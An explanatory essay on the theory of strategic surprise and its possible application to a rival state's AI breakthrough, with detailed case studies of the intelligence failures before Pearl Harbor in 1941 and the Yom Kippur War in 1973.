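# Strategic Surprise and the Possibility of an Unforeseen AI Breakthrough by a Rival State

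## What counts as a strategic surprise?

Scholars of war and intelligence call an event a strategic surprise when it overturns a government's planning assumptions, catches the government unprepared and forces a major response. They began to study such events closely after the Second World War, starting with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and later turning to the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, became the standard case of technological surprise. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, writers on security have applied the same ideas to artificial intelligence.

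The central puzzle of strategic surprise is that governments often fail to foresee events even when they have good evidence that they are coming. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 history of Pearl Harbor shaped the field, wrote that if American intelligence had failed to see Japan's intentions, "it was not for want of the relevant materials" (reprinted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*). She believed the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. Collecting more information is therefore not an obvious solution, and much of the theory concerns what else goes wrong.

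### The basic terms

Wohlstetter described the analyst's problem with two terms from communications engineering, signal and noise. A signal is evidence that points to a coming event, such as the movement of Russian forces towards Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. Noise is the irrelevant, misleading or contradictory evidence from which analysts must pick out signals. Russia added noise in 2022 by making its preparations look like training exercises, an example from Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

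Warning can be strategic or tactical. Strategic warning is notice that a rival intends or is able to do something, without the date or details. American analysts in Vietnam had strategic warning before the Tet Offensive of 1968, because they had detected a communist build-up. Tactical warning is notice of the time, place or form of a specific event. The same analysts lacked tactical warning, since they did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday.

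An intelligence failure is a failure to collect, interpret or pass on information that decision makers needed. In 2002, for example, the US intelligence community judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but American troops later found no such programmes.

Strategic surprise can happen without an intelligence failure. In 1962 Washington already knew about Soviet nuclear missiles but was surprised that Moscow dared to put them in Cuba, within range of the continental United States. Not every surprise is strategic, however. William Inboden, in a 2017 memo for the Atlantic Council, gives the example of Gambia, where Adama Barrow's election victory over Yahya Jammeh surprised outside observers but did not change the assumptions of larger powers.

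### Evidence, reading and action

After a surprise, people usually ask why nobody saw it coming. This question combines three others: whether evidence existed, whether analysts read it correctly, and whether leaders acted on it.

Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, distinguished several sources of surprise in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, part of which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces. They include dangers that nobody had thought of, dangers that each official assumed a colleague was handling, procrastination, decisions delayed by disagreement among officials, and the inability of individuals to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion". Schelling lists real novelty on the enemy's side and bad luck last. Most of the earlier items describe people who had some warning but did not act.

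Past surprises resulted from failures at different stages. Before the Iranian revolution, as Bar (2025) recounts in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Western and Israeli services relied on the Shah's own security organs to judge the country's stability. They had no record of the discontent, though they could have found it. In the Iraq estimate, analysts knew that Saddam Hussein had used weapons of mass destruction, practised deception and obstructed inspectors, but they drew the wrong conclusion. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign-intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing fragments of information in time. Before COVID-19, leaders received numerous warnings of a global pandemic but were busy with current events.

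Langan Riekhof and Lin list several reasons why a leader can receive a warning and still be unprepared. The warning may come too early, the event may look improbable, more immediate threats may take priority, or the message may not fit the leader's agenda. They add that policymakers can deflect blame for their own inaction as long as reviews dwell on failures of warning. The difference between a missing warning and an unheeded one also matters for remedies, because better intelligence collection does little for a cabinet that has the report and sets it aside.

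A single surprise can involve both deception by the attacker and several kinds of failure by the defender. The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* describes the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 as an intelligence failure that was "also a defense and policy failure", and attributes it partly to Hamas's deception.

### Situational and fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, distinguished situational surprise, which shows that one estimate was wrong, from fundamental surprise, which shows that a whole picture of the world was wrong. Writers on Lanir explain the distinction with a joke about Noah Webster, the American dictionary-maker. In the usual version, Webster comes home and finds his wife in the arms of a servant. She says that he has surprised her, and he replies that she has astonished him. She knew about the affair and misjudged only when he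 would return, whereas he has to revise what he believed about his marriage. Woods, Dekker and colleagues write in *Error Information* that the incident showed Webster only the tip of an iceberg.

The story is almost certainly an invention. O'Toole (2013), in *Anecdote*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, could find no printed version earlier than 1896, half a century after Webster's death. *Secret erotic life of lexicographers*, another message to the list, reproduces the 1896 text, in which the roles are reversed and Mrs. Webster walks in on her husband, who corrects her grammar. By 1906 a druggists' magazine had printed the same joke with Samuel Johnson in place of Webster. The distinction still holds, because in every version the person caught is surprised and the person who walks in is astonished.

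Lanir drew four contrasts, which two University of Florida researchers summarise in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*:

- A situational surprise is compatible with earlier beliefs about how things work, while a fundamental surprise refutes them.
- People can say in advance what to watch for in the situational case. In the fundamental case they cannot.
- Advance information averts a situational surprise, but it brings a fundamental one about.
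- Learning from a situational surprise seems easy, and learning from a fundamental one is hard.

The Websters' story illustrates the third contrast. A note saying that her husband would be home early would have prevented the wife's surprise, but Webster would have been just as astonished to read about the affair as to see it.

The fourth is the one that matters in practice, and the Florida researchers illustrate it with a hospital whose computers went down for 67 hours. A piece of hardware had failed, as had happened 13 years before, and staff treated the outage as a familiar problem. Then the technicians discovered that an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so nobody in their department could restart the system. They had wrongly believed that they understood their own machines. That lesson stayed largely within the computing department, while the rest of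 the hospital continued to blame the broken part, an explanation that was true but incomplete.

Real events can be hard to classify as situational or fundamental surprises. Bar treats the 1973 war as situational because Egypt and Syria were already the main targets of Israeli intelligence, yet Lanir developed the idea of fundamental surprise from that same war. They differ because Bar asks whether the threat lay within the field an intelligence service was watching, while Lanir asks whether a nation's beliefs about itself and its enemies survived. Bar's test has the advantage that an outsider can apply it, and it also predicts how fast a service will recover. A service already has linguists, sources and methods in place for a known enemy, but it may need years to build them for an unfamiliar one.

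Bar's clearest technological example is the atomic bomb. Japan's leaders knew of the science behind it but thought the weapon infeasible, and did not expect the United States to build and use one. They suffered a fundamental surprise despite knowing about the technology in general terms.

### "Failure of imagination"

Bar also puts September 11 in the fundamental class, because US intelligence requirements did not include the use of hijacked airliners as weapons. The phrase most people now use for such cases, "failure of imagination", comes from the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. The Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and judged the failure of imagination the most important.

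Failure of imagination means not considering a possibility, so that nobody looks for evidence of it or recognises the evidence when it turns up. Bar describes how an intelligence service can reinforce this failure by asking for information about the threats it knows. It gets back information about those threats, which strengthens its belief that they are the ones that matter. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for analysts, lists failure of imagination among the barriers to early warning.

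The phrase can mislead readers into thinking that nobody had had the idea. The Commission itself recorded that NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, had imagined aircraft as weapons and had designed exercises around planes arriving from overseas. Individuals had thought of it, but no institution turned the idea into questions for its intelligence collectors and into plans.

### What makes a technological surprise strategic

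In May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin made the fullest recent attempt to apply these ideas to technology, drawing four criteria from a review of historical cases.

One definition of strategic surprise has four criteria. The first is who causes the surprise. A capability that is new to a rival can be strategic even if the United States had it earlier. The second is who is surprised. This must be a decision maker responsible for overall policy in the area, even if specialists saw the development coming. Third, the disruption must be deep and widespread within at least one domain. Fourth, the event must call for a major response, such as a large shift of resources, new institutions or reformed policy.

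Strategic technological surprises can be defined as technology-related developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain", and so require a major response. They need not involve a hostile plan, since a technology may change so much that its effects matter more than who built it. Surprise can arise at six points in a technology's life, and one case may involve several of them.

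| Point in the technology's life | How the surprise arises | Example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery overturns accepted science | Prions, in 1982, challenged the view that infection requires DNA or RNA |
| Timing | A technology arrives when planners do not expect it | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years before US estimates had placed it |
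| Application | People find a use that the makers did not intend | Soldiers in Ukraine turned hobby drones into artillery spotters and grenade carriers |
| Diffusion | Adoption outruns norms and standards | Facebook grew from a student network into a global source of news in about a decade |
| Secondary implications | Effects appear later, often in another field | Asbestos had many industrial uses before doctors linked it to cancer |
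| Compounding effects | Several technologies or social changes combine | The internet reached ordinary people through personal computers and smartphones, and then hosted platforms that polarised politics |

Langan Riekhof and Lin think new technologies have become less likely to cause surprise when they first emerge, because researchers now work in the open. They expect more trouble from unplanned uses and slow effects. This is a judgement they make without counting cases, but the CIA's training aid, which is based on more than two dozen intelligence surprises between 1939 and 2010, lends it some support. The aid distinguishes sudden hostile action, the abrupt failure of a system such as a state or an economy, and long "tectonic" change, which includes technological revolutions. The force driving tectonic change is usually well known, but observers fail to grasp its scale. However, the aid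 classes military-technological surprise as sudden hostile action, so a technology can surprise a government in either way.

Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that the criterion of response makes the label "a somewhat discretionary decision", because policymakers' reaction helps determine whether a surprise is strategic. Taken literally, the criterion would also be circular. Officials could justify spending billions in response to a rival's invention by calling it a strategic surprise, then cite the spending as proof that it was one. On the same reading, a government that ignored every surprise would never suffer a strategic one.

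The definition is not circular if a strategic surprise is an event that *warrants* a major response, whether or not it gets one. Langan Riekhof and Lin first define it this way, but then speak of how policymakers actually react. Inboden's earlier definition, on which they draw, supports the first version. It says the surprise must "demand" a meaningful response, and he adds that a government's first response is often inadequate, which makes sense only if an event can warrant a response it does not get. On this reading, the test is whether leaving policy unchanged would have seriously harmed the government. A historian can also check the other three criteria without looking at the response.

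The reaction to an event still matters in judging whether it was a strategic surprise, because the reaction is sometimes part of the damage. Inboden gives the example of the Tet Offensive, which may have been a battlefield victory for the United States but eroded public support for the war and the credibility of Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

Two weaknesses remain. Lists of strategic surprises will over-represent episodes that drew strong reactions, justified or not, and will tend to omit developments that governments wrongly dismissed. It is also often unclear until later whether an event qualifies. The Tunisian protests of December 2010 surprised the US government, but according to Inboden they became strategic only the following month, when the uprisings spread to Egypt. The term is therefore more useful for classifying past cases than for helping officials judge how much to worry as events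 unfold.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, and compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run it. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, that anyone can download and run. Compute depends on specialised chips, which a government can stop at a border. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times. These export controls limit hardware, but developers can still use better methods to improve algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability they get from a given amount of compute. Langan Riekhof and Lin report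 that Chinese engineers responded to the controls by tailoring their software closely to the chips they had.

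## How were the warning signs lost before Pearl Harbor?

On Sunday 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and killed 2,403 Americans. Seven administrative investigations and a congressional inquiry followed, and Congress published the evidence in 39 volumes. The Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, condensed the inquiry's findings on intelligence into a short digest, *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946). Most of the blame fell on the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short, whose Army forces had the job of defending it from air attack.

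### What Washington and Hawaii knew

An air raid on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in US fleet exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a rumour from the Peruvian minister that Japan would make a surprise attack on the base if relations broke down. According to ibiblio's *Index of Exhibits* from the congressional hearings, the Navy passed this to the Pacific Fleet on 1 February. Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander, wrote to Washington that month that he thought a surprise attack possible, and in March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii jointly described how such an attack might come without warning.

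The best secret source was MAGIC, the code name for decrypted messages between Tokyo and its diplomats. Only a handful of senior people in Washington read them, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned of the breach. Short had no clearance, and the Army did not trust its own codes to carry the material to Hawaii. The CIA veteran Harold Ford (1991) recounts in *The Primary Purpose of National Estimating* that the Navy sometimes sent Kimmel paraphrases, but for four months, until late November, it shared none of the decrypts from Japan's main diplomatic cipher with him. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, believed that Kimmel was getting them. Cox (2021), the Navy's director of history, adds in *Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941* that Kimmel had received a couple of decrypts by accident in July, guessed that there were more, and kept asking.

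MAGIC gave Washington strategic warning of a war. On 22 November, for instance, Tokyo told its ambassador that talks with the United States had to succeed by the 29th, because after that things would happen "automatically". But the message did not reveal where Japan would strike, or even whether it would start with American territory.

One group of messages did concern Pearl Harbor. In September the codebreakers learned of a Japanese berthing plan, which divided the harbour into five areas so that the consulate could report more exactly where each warship lay. On 15 November Tokyo asked for these reports at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra secrecy. American translators did not finish that message until 3 December. Intelligence officers in Washington had this material and did not send it to Kimmel or Short. The officers could easily take it for routine thoroughness, since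 Japanese agents were also watching Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. The congressional committee accepted that nobody could have concluded from the messages that Japan was planning to bomb the ships, but thought the commanders at Pearl Harbor should have been told of the special interest in their base. Japanese officers questioned after the war did not list the berthing plan among the information the attackers used, so if they remembered correctly, the most incriminating document in the American files had little to do with the attack.

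On 27 November Washington sent Kimmel a "war warning" and told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. Asked to report what he had done, Short replied that he had put his command on alert against sabotage. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, did not tell him that this was too little. Short had his aircraft lined up in rows so that sentries could guard them, which also made them easier for Japanese pilots to hit. Kimmel had reasons to think Washington expected an attack elsewhere. No warning he received named Pearl Harbor as a target, and Washington was taking fighters away from Hawaii over his protests. Fearing it would provoke Japan, Washington also cut short an exercise in which he had planned a mock carrier strike on the base from the north.

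In the first week of December naval intelligence lost track of the Japanese carriers. On the 1st, Japanese warships changed their radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, told him that there was no reliable information on four of the carriers. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu, without anyone knowing. Layton agreed that they could, though he hoped somebody would have spotted them by then. So the right person had this signal and even voiced the correct interpretation. But the Navy had lost the carriers several times that year, once for three weeks, and Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters, when they were actually sailing towards him in radio silence.

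At about the same time, Tokyo ordered several of its embassies and consulates to destroy codes and secret papers. Washington forwarded the news to Hawaii, and expert witnesses later agreed almost unanimously that in December 1941 such an order meant war. Kimmel did not read it that way. The order was also consistent with a war in Southeast Asia, since Manila, Singapore and Batavia (now Jakarta) were among the posts that received it.

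On 6 December the FBI gave the Army and Navy in Hawaii a transcript of a telephone call between a member of the Mori family in Honolulu and someone in Japan, who asked about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. The speakers also discussed flowers, perhaps in code. The Navy put the transcript aside for its linguists, and Kimmel did not see it before the attack. Short saw it that evening, but he and his intelligence chief thought the assistant who brought it might be "too intelligence conscious".

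The next morning Washington decided to send an explicit warning. The Army's circuits were down, and the officer in charge sent it by Western Union, a commercial telegraph company, although the Navy's circuits were working. The telegram left at about 6:30 a.m. Honolulu time and arrived after the attack, according to the official findings reproduced in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. Meanwhile, an American patrol had sighted and attacked a submarine off the harbour mouth. Earlier contacts had proved false, so duty officers wanted confirmation, and the report did not reach Kimmel in time. Radar operators then detected a large group of aircraft about 130 miles away. Their lieutenant was expecting American B-17 bombers from California and told them not to worry. The first bombs fell less than an hour later.

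### Wohlstetter's argument about noise

Roberta Wohlstetter studied this record at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) recounts that the Pentagon at first classified her manuscript, so she could not read her own research. Her explanation starts with a warning about hindsight. In a 1965 essay excerpted by SKMurphy, she compared historians to someone who turns to the last page of a detective story and then finds the clues easy to spot. They forget the confusion first and remember only the true signals.

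Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. A good example is the imaginary intelligence estimate in Ford's article, dated 4 December 1941. In it, a dissenting minority lists the missing carriers, the changed call signs, Grew's rumour, Japanese interest in a British torpedo attack on the Italian fleet at Taranto, and unconfirmed reports of torpedo practice in southern Japan. American officers really did know every item. Listed together, they make Hawaii look like an obvious target. But Ford chose them knowing where Japan had attacked, and he notes that a complete estimate would also have included the many reasons for thinking an attack on Hawaii unlikely.

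American officers in 1941 had reasons to expect an attack elsewhere. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) describes competing signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and other evidence that suggested the Panama Canal or the Philippines. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, reports in The New York Review of Books that between 1 August and 6 December 1941 the Americans deciphered 59 Japanese messages about ship movements that concerned the Philippines, 23 about Panama and 20 about Pearl Harbor. An analyst going by these counts would have expected an attack on the Philippines, and Japan did attack there within hours of attacking Hawaii. Noise in Wohlstetter's sense therefore includes accurate evidence of something else, which is one reason it is so hard to discard.

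Secrecy and divided responsibility made the sorting harder. In Washington, the few people cleared for MAGIC each went through hundreds of raw decrypts, and nobody wrote an overall assessment. The Army watched the Japanese army and the Navy watched the Japanese navy. On 1 December, naval intelligence drafted a report that included Hawaii among several possible targets, but never issued it because the Navy's war planners demanded changes that the drafters would not accept. In Hawaii, Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army would have its radar, guns and fighters on alert, so each commander saw reason to do less himself.

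Finally, repeated alarms had dulled attention. Washington had sent vague alerts throughout 1941, and Short later testified that they made an immediate war seem less likely. Officers who gave warnings also lost credibility. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who ran the Far East section of Army intelligence, predicted from MAGIC that fighting would begin on 30 November. He was wrong by only a week, but he was trusted less after the day passed quietly.

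Wohlstetter concluded that capable people working in good faith could miss the attack because they had so much information and it was divided among their offices. Sorting the information better would therefore help but could never bring certainty, so she ended her book by urging plans that don't depend on it.

### Schelling's "poverty of expectations"

Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book makes a point that readers often confuse with hers. He wrote that the danger lay less in reading signals with too little skill than in "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely. He thought that few governments had been more expectant than the American one in 1941, but it expected the wrong thing.

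The radar sighting shows most clearly how the noise account differs from Schelling's. There was very little noise. The operators saw a large, clear echo and reported it to the lieutenant, who dismissed it because he had a friendly explanation ready and no hostile one. Filtering out competing evidence would not have helped him, but already expecting that a large unidentified formation might be Japanese would have. In the noise account, an analyst is looking for the signal and cannot pick it out, while in Schelling's nobody is really looking. Wohlstetter saw the connection herself and wrote that signals are especially hard to hear when one is listening for the wrong one.

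Schelling also described how planners exclude an expectation: a contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange, so they think it improbable and do not consider it seriously. The commanders in Hawaii and their staffs had thought of an air raid but rated its chances as practically nil while the fleet was there, so Schelling's account fits better than the idea that nobody had thought of one. The Navy's war plans officer told Kimmel that it would "never" happen.

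Technology was part of the reason. American torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed deeper water than Pearl Harbor had, so many officers inferred that Japanese ones did too, and Stark turned down Kimmel's request for anti-torpedo nets on these grounds in February 1941. The Japanese did not find a fin design that worked in shallow water until late October, after much trial and error, and according to Cox, no American knew of it. Kimmel expected bombs at worst, which he thought were much less dangerous to battleships than torpedoes, and he imagined a raid by a single carrier because American carriers operated singly. The missed signs of an attack therefore explain only part of the surprise, because the Americans also misjudged what an attack could do.

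Officials also relied on deterrence. Washington had stationed the fleet in Hawaii partly to discourage Japan, and Kimmel's predecessor, James Richardson, lost his job after arguing that basing it there was provocative and left it vulnerable. Schelling commented that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". Officials who count on a force to prevent war are slow to see that an enemy might start one by attacking it.

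### Were there enough good signals?

Kahn disputes Wohlstetter and Schelling's shared premise that the government was well informed. He agrees that some decrypts showed war was probable, but no intercept mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The Japanese hand-carried every message that named the target. Nobody could have predicted a Sunday morning raid on the best-defended American naval base from a general expectation of war. In his view the failure was "one not of analysis, but of collection", and preventing it would have taken years of earlier effort: spies in Japanese ministries, regular reconnaissance flights over the Japanese fleet, listening posts on ships near Japan and a much larger codebreaking staff.

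He overstates the case when he adds that not one shred of intelligence ever mentioned such an attack, because Grew's cable did. But the cable reported a rumour, ten months before the attack, and his claim about the intercepts still holds.

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, took a similar position and supported it by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort worked night and day on the Japanese naval code JN-25, of which the Americans had previously read little or nothing. By the spring they could read part of it, and they concluded that Japan was about to attack the American base on Midway Island. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), Layton's forecast came only nine days before the Japanese carriers appeared. That gave Admiral Chester Nimitz,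 Kimmel's successor, just enough time to repair the carrier *Yorktown* and position three carriers in wait. The most persuasive evidence for Levite's position is that Rochefort and Layton, who had both been in Hawaii in December and had failed with poor material, succeeded once they had good material.

But other things had also changed by June 1942. The two countries were at war, so Nimitz did not have to be convinced that Japan would attack Americans, and he could move his carriers without worrying about provoking Japan. Dahl partly accounts for this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*. He agrees with Levite that precise tactical intelligence matters more than imagination or better analysis, but adds that leaders must be willing to listen to it.

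Richard Betts, the best-known defender of the view that intelligence failures are inevitable, replied directly to Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). His view rests on the premise, summed up by Wirtz (2024) in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, that accurate signals are already somewhere in the "pipeline" before any significant failure. If this is right, Levite cannot generalise from Pearl Harbor to a remedy for surprise, because officials could collect more intelligence and still miss the signals. But the premise is hard to refute, because after a disaster an investigator with enough files can nearly always find something that pointed to it. Before accepting such a signal as a counterexample to Levite, one has to ask how strongly it pointed to that event when it arrived, and hindsight makes that hard to judge.

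The dispute is partly about what the signals were needed for. Kahn and Levite seem to be right that the United States lacked the intelligence to predict the date and place of the raid, but putting Hawaii on full alert required much less. The congressional committee concluded that Kimmel and Short had enough information to judge their situation correctly. Cox, who is far kinder to Kimmel, believes the withheld decrypts would have shown him that Pearl Harbor was a target. Even Kahn thinks Kimmel should have been told about the five harbour areas, and he faults both commanders for taking too few precautions.

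The two views lead to different spending. Someone persuaded by Wohlstetter would pay for an office that sees all the evidence and let more commanders read it. The committee leaned this way when it recommended integrating Army and Navy intelligence and relaxing secrecy where it hampered an organisation's work. Someone persuaded by Kahn or Levite would buy agents, aircraft and codebreakers. Some of the evidence from 1941 supports both views. Codebreakers intercepted several important messages that nobody translated before the attack, including Tokyo's first question about certain defences of the fleet in Pearl Harbor. They were short of staff and also gave traffic with the Honolulu consulate a low priority because it did not use Japan's best ciphers.

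## Why did Israel discount the warnings it had in 1973?

Israeli intelligence knew far more about its enemies in the autumn of 1973 than American intelligence had known about Japan in 1941. It had photographs of the Egyptian and Syrian armies massing and an agent close to the Egyptian president, and a friendly king had warned the prime minister in person. Egypt and Syria still surprised Israel when they attacked together at about 2 p.m. on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had held since the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel recovered within days and finished with the upper hand, but CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) puts Israeli deaths at 2,569.

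Israel depended on warning more than most countries do. About three quarters of its army were reservists, who needed a day or more to reach the front, and the general staff relied on intelligence to give enough notice to call them up.

### The Concept

Military intelligence judged the risk of war from a set of assumptions that Israelis later called the Concept. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the failure, identified two premises. First, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields. Second, Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not have the aircraft, so the Concept implied that neither country would attack yet. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) applies the second premise to both countries, with each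 needing the other because Israel could otherwise turn its full strength on one of them.

The first premise came from good evidence. Oren, a journalist who covers Israeli defence, calls it an "intelligence gem" that the agent Ashraf Marwan had taken from Egyptian discussions and documents. The Egyptian general staff did think this way for a time. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) reports that in 1971 and 1972 the general staff warned that even a limited ground operation could end in disaster without adequate defences against aircraft, and doubted that its forces could integrate modern Soviet weapons. In July 1972 President Anwar Sadat expelled some 20,000 Soviet advisers, which Israelis saw as further weakening Egypt. Sadat also repeatedly threatened war without starting one, so each quiet year seemed to confirm the Concept.

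During 1972 Sadat changed his plan to a limited war. His army would cross the canal, take a strip of Sinai and stay within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles. The shock would restart diplomacy over the land Israel had captured. An army under missile cover did not have to destroy Israeli airfields, so the first premise no longer described what Sadat thought he needed.

Israeli analysts could easily miss this change because they checked the Concept by watching for aircraft deliveries. The aircraft had not arrived, and analysts did not expect them before 1974 or 1975, so the condition for war still appeared unmet, although Sadat had dropped it. What an enemy needs depends on his aims, which analysts cannot learn by counting aircraft.

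Egypt may even have come close to satisfying the Concept as originally stated. In 1973 it received Soviet Scud missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Oren dates their arrival to early summer and Ben-Zvi to late August. Analysts argued over whether the missiles were operational and under Egyptian control, and concluded that they probably were not. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, classifies the war as a "behavioral surprise", in which an opponent acts against expectations that were once realistic but had become outdated.

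### The false alarm of spring 1973

In April and May 1973, reports of a coming Egyptian attack led General David Elazar, the chief of staff, to raise the army's readiness at considerable expense. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. Egypt held a large exercise, Tahrir 23, but did not attack.

In October, anyone who disagreed with Zeira had to argue against the man who had been right in May. The Israelis had also grown used to seeing huge Egyptian deployments along the canal and had a ready explanation for them. Before Pearl Harbor, Colonel Bratton had lost credibility because his warning gave the wrong date. In Israel, the quiet spring instead strengthened Zeira's position, because he had dismissed the warning.

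Yet the absence of war in May did not prove that the warning had been wrong, since an enemy that sees a mobilisation may call off its attack. Oren points out that if Israel had mobilised in time in October, Sadat could have cancelled his attack, mocked the Israelis as prone to panic and waited for another chance. An intelligence chief who predicts peace gains credit whenever no war follows, even if the alert he thought unnecessary prevented it.

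### Explaining the warnings away

The first strong signals that autumn came from Syria. On 24 September Major General Yitzhak Hoffi, who commanded Israel's northern front, reported that Syrian armour was massing at an unprecedented rate. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, visited the Golan two days later. He noticed above all that Syria had put its anti-aircraft missiles at the front rather than around Damascus. Thirty-one batteries now covered the Golan, up from one in January. Ben-Zvi shows that Dayan took this as a sign of a coming attack and worried constantly about the Israeli settlements there. By 5 October Israel had increased its tanks on the Golan from 70 to 188. Military intelligence was much less worried. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

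The Concept's second premise, that Syria would fight only alongside Egypt, could have helped Israel foresee a war on two fronts. If it was true, strong evidence of a Syrian attack was also evidence of an Egyptian one. Military intelligence instead started from Egypt, which it judged not ready for war, and concluded that the Syrian deployment must be defensive. Dayan in effect dropped the premise and expected a limited attack by Syria alone.

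On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan came to Israel in secret and warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that an attack was coming. Israelis have argued ever since about how much he told her. Oren emphasises that Hussein's information was limited. It came from a senior Syrian commander, recruited by Jordan, who knew about Syrian plans and deployments but not President Hafez al-Assad's calculations. The commander could not have given the date, because the Egyptian and Syrian staffs did not ratify it until 3 October. Hussein's visit therefore gave Israel no tactical warning, only the strategic warning it already had from Sadat's speeches.

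Israeli military intelligence explained the Egyptian build-up as another exercise, Tahrir 41, which was due to end on 7 October. It had to explain more and more activity this way. By 29 September the Israelis had noticed that the Egyptians were practising with whole divisions and had stockpiled more ammunition than in any earlier exercise. On 1 October, observation posts along the canal reported that Egyptian soldiers were clearing minefields, building roads and bringing up pontoon bridges. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Southern Command, submitted papers to his superior that pointed to preparations for war, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts. Some officers also remembered that the Soviet Union had used an exercise to hide its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

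An exercise is a convenient explanation for a military buildup because an army rehearsing an attack does most of what it would do before a real one. To tell the two apart, analysts have to look for things an army would not bother to do in a rehearsal. The Israelis had found several, and the Commission later described the Egyptian and Syrian deployments as unprecedented in the size of the forces and the direction they faced.

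On the evening of 4 October, Israel learned that Soviet aircraft were arriving in Cairo and Damascus to evacuate the families of Soviet advisers. Zeira admitted that this troubled him more than anything else. He had no convincing innocent explanation for it, but he still did not expect an attack. The news had more effect on Dayan, who until then had expected fighting only in the north. The next day Israel put its regular forces on high alert but did not call up the reserves. Military intelligence's summary that day still described war as of "low probability", and even "lower than low".

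The last warning came from Marwan, an aide to Sadat and the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser. He met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London on the night before the war. (Ben-Zvi dates Zamir's information to the morning of the 5th, but this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's chronology.) At about 4:30 a.m. on 6 October, Zeira announced that the enemy would attack at 6 p.m. that day. The attack came at 2 p.m. At a meeting in Meir's office at 8:05 a.m., Elazar called Marwan's message authentic. According to CIE's summary of the minutes, Zeira still doubted that Sadat would attack, because he thought Sadat did not have to go to war.

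### Was Marwan working for Egypt?

Zeira later argued that Marwan had been a double agent. Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* treats this as an attempt to clear his own department, and he had a motive to do so. But others without his personal stake have agreed with him. ICGS names Shlomo Gazit, a later head of military intelligence, among those who suspected Marwan. In September 2025 (Egypt Today, *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was 'spearhead of Egyptian deception'*, 2025), the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published an investigation by its reporter Ronen Bergman. He concluded that Marwan had deceived Israel as part of an Egyptian plan, according to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*.

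In *A Question of Loyalty*, Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, finds the arguments that Marwan was a double agent groundless. A CIA review of his book on Marwan found his case convincing. Middle East Eye's *Israel* reports that David Barnea, while head of the Mossad, also denied that Marwan was a double agent.

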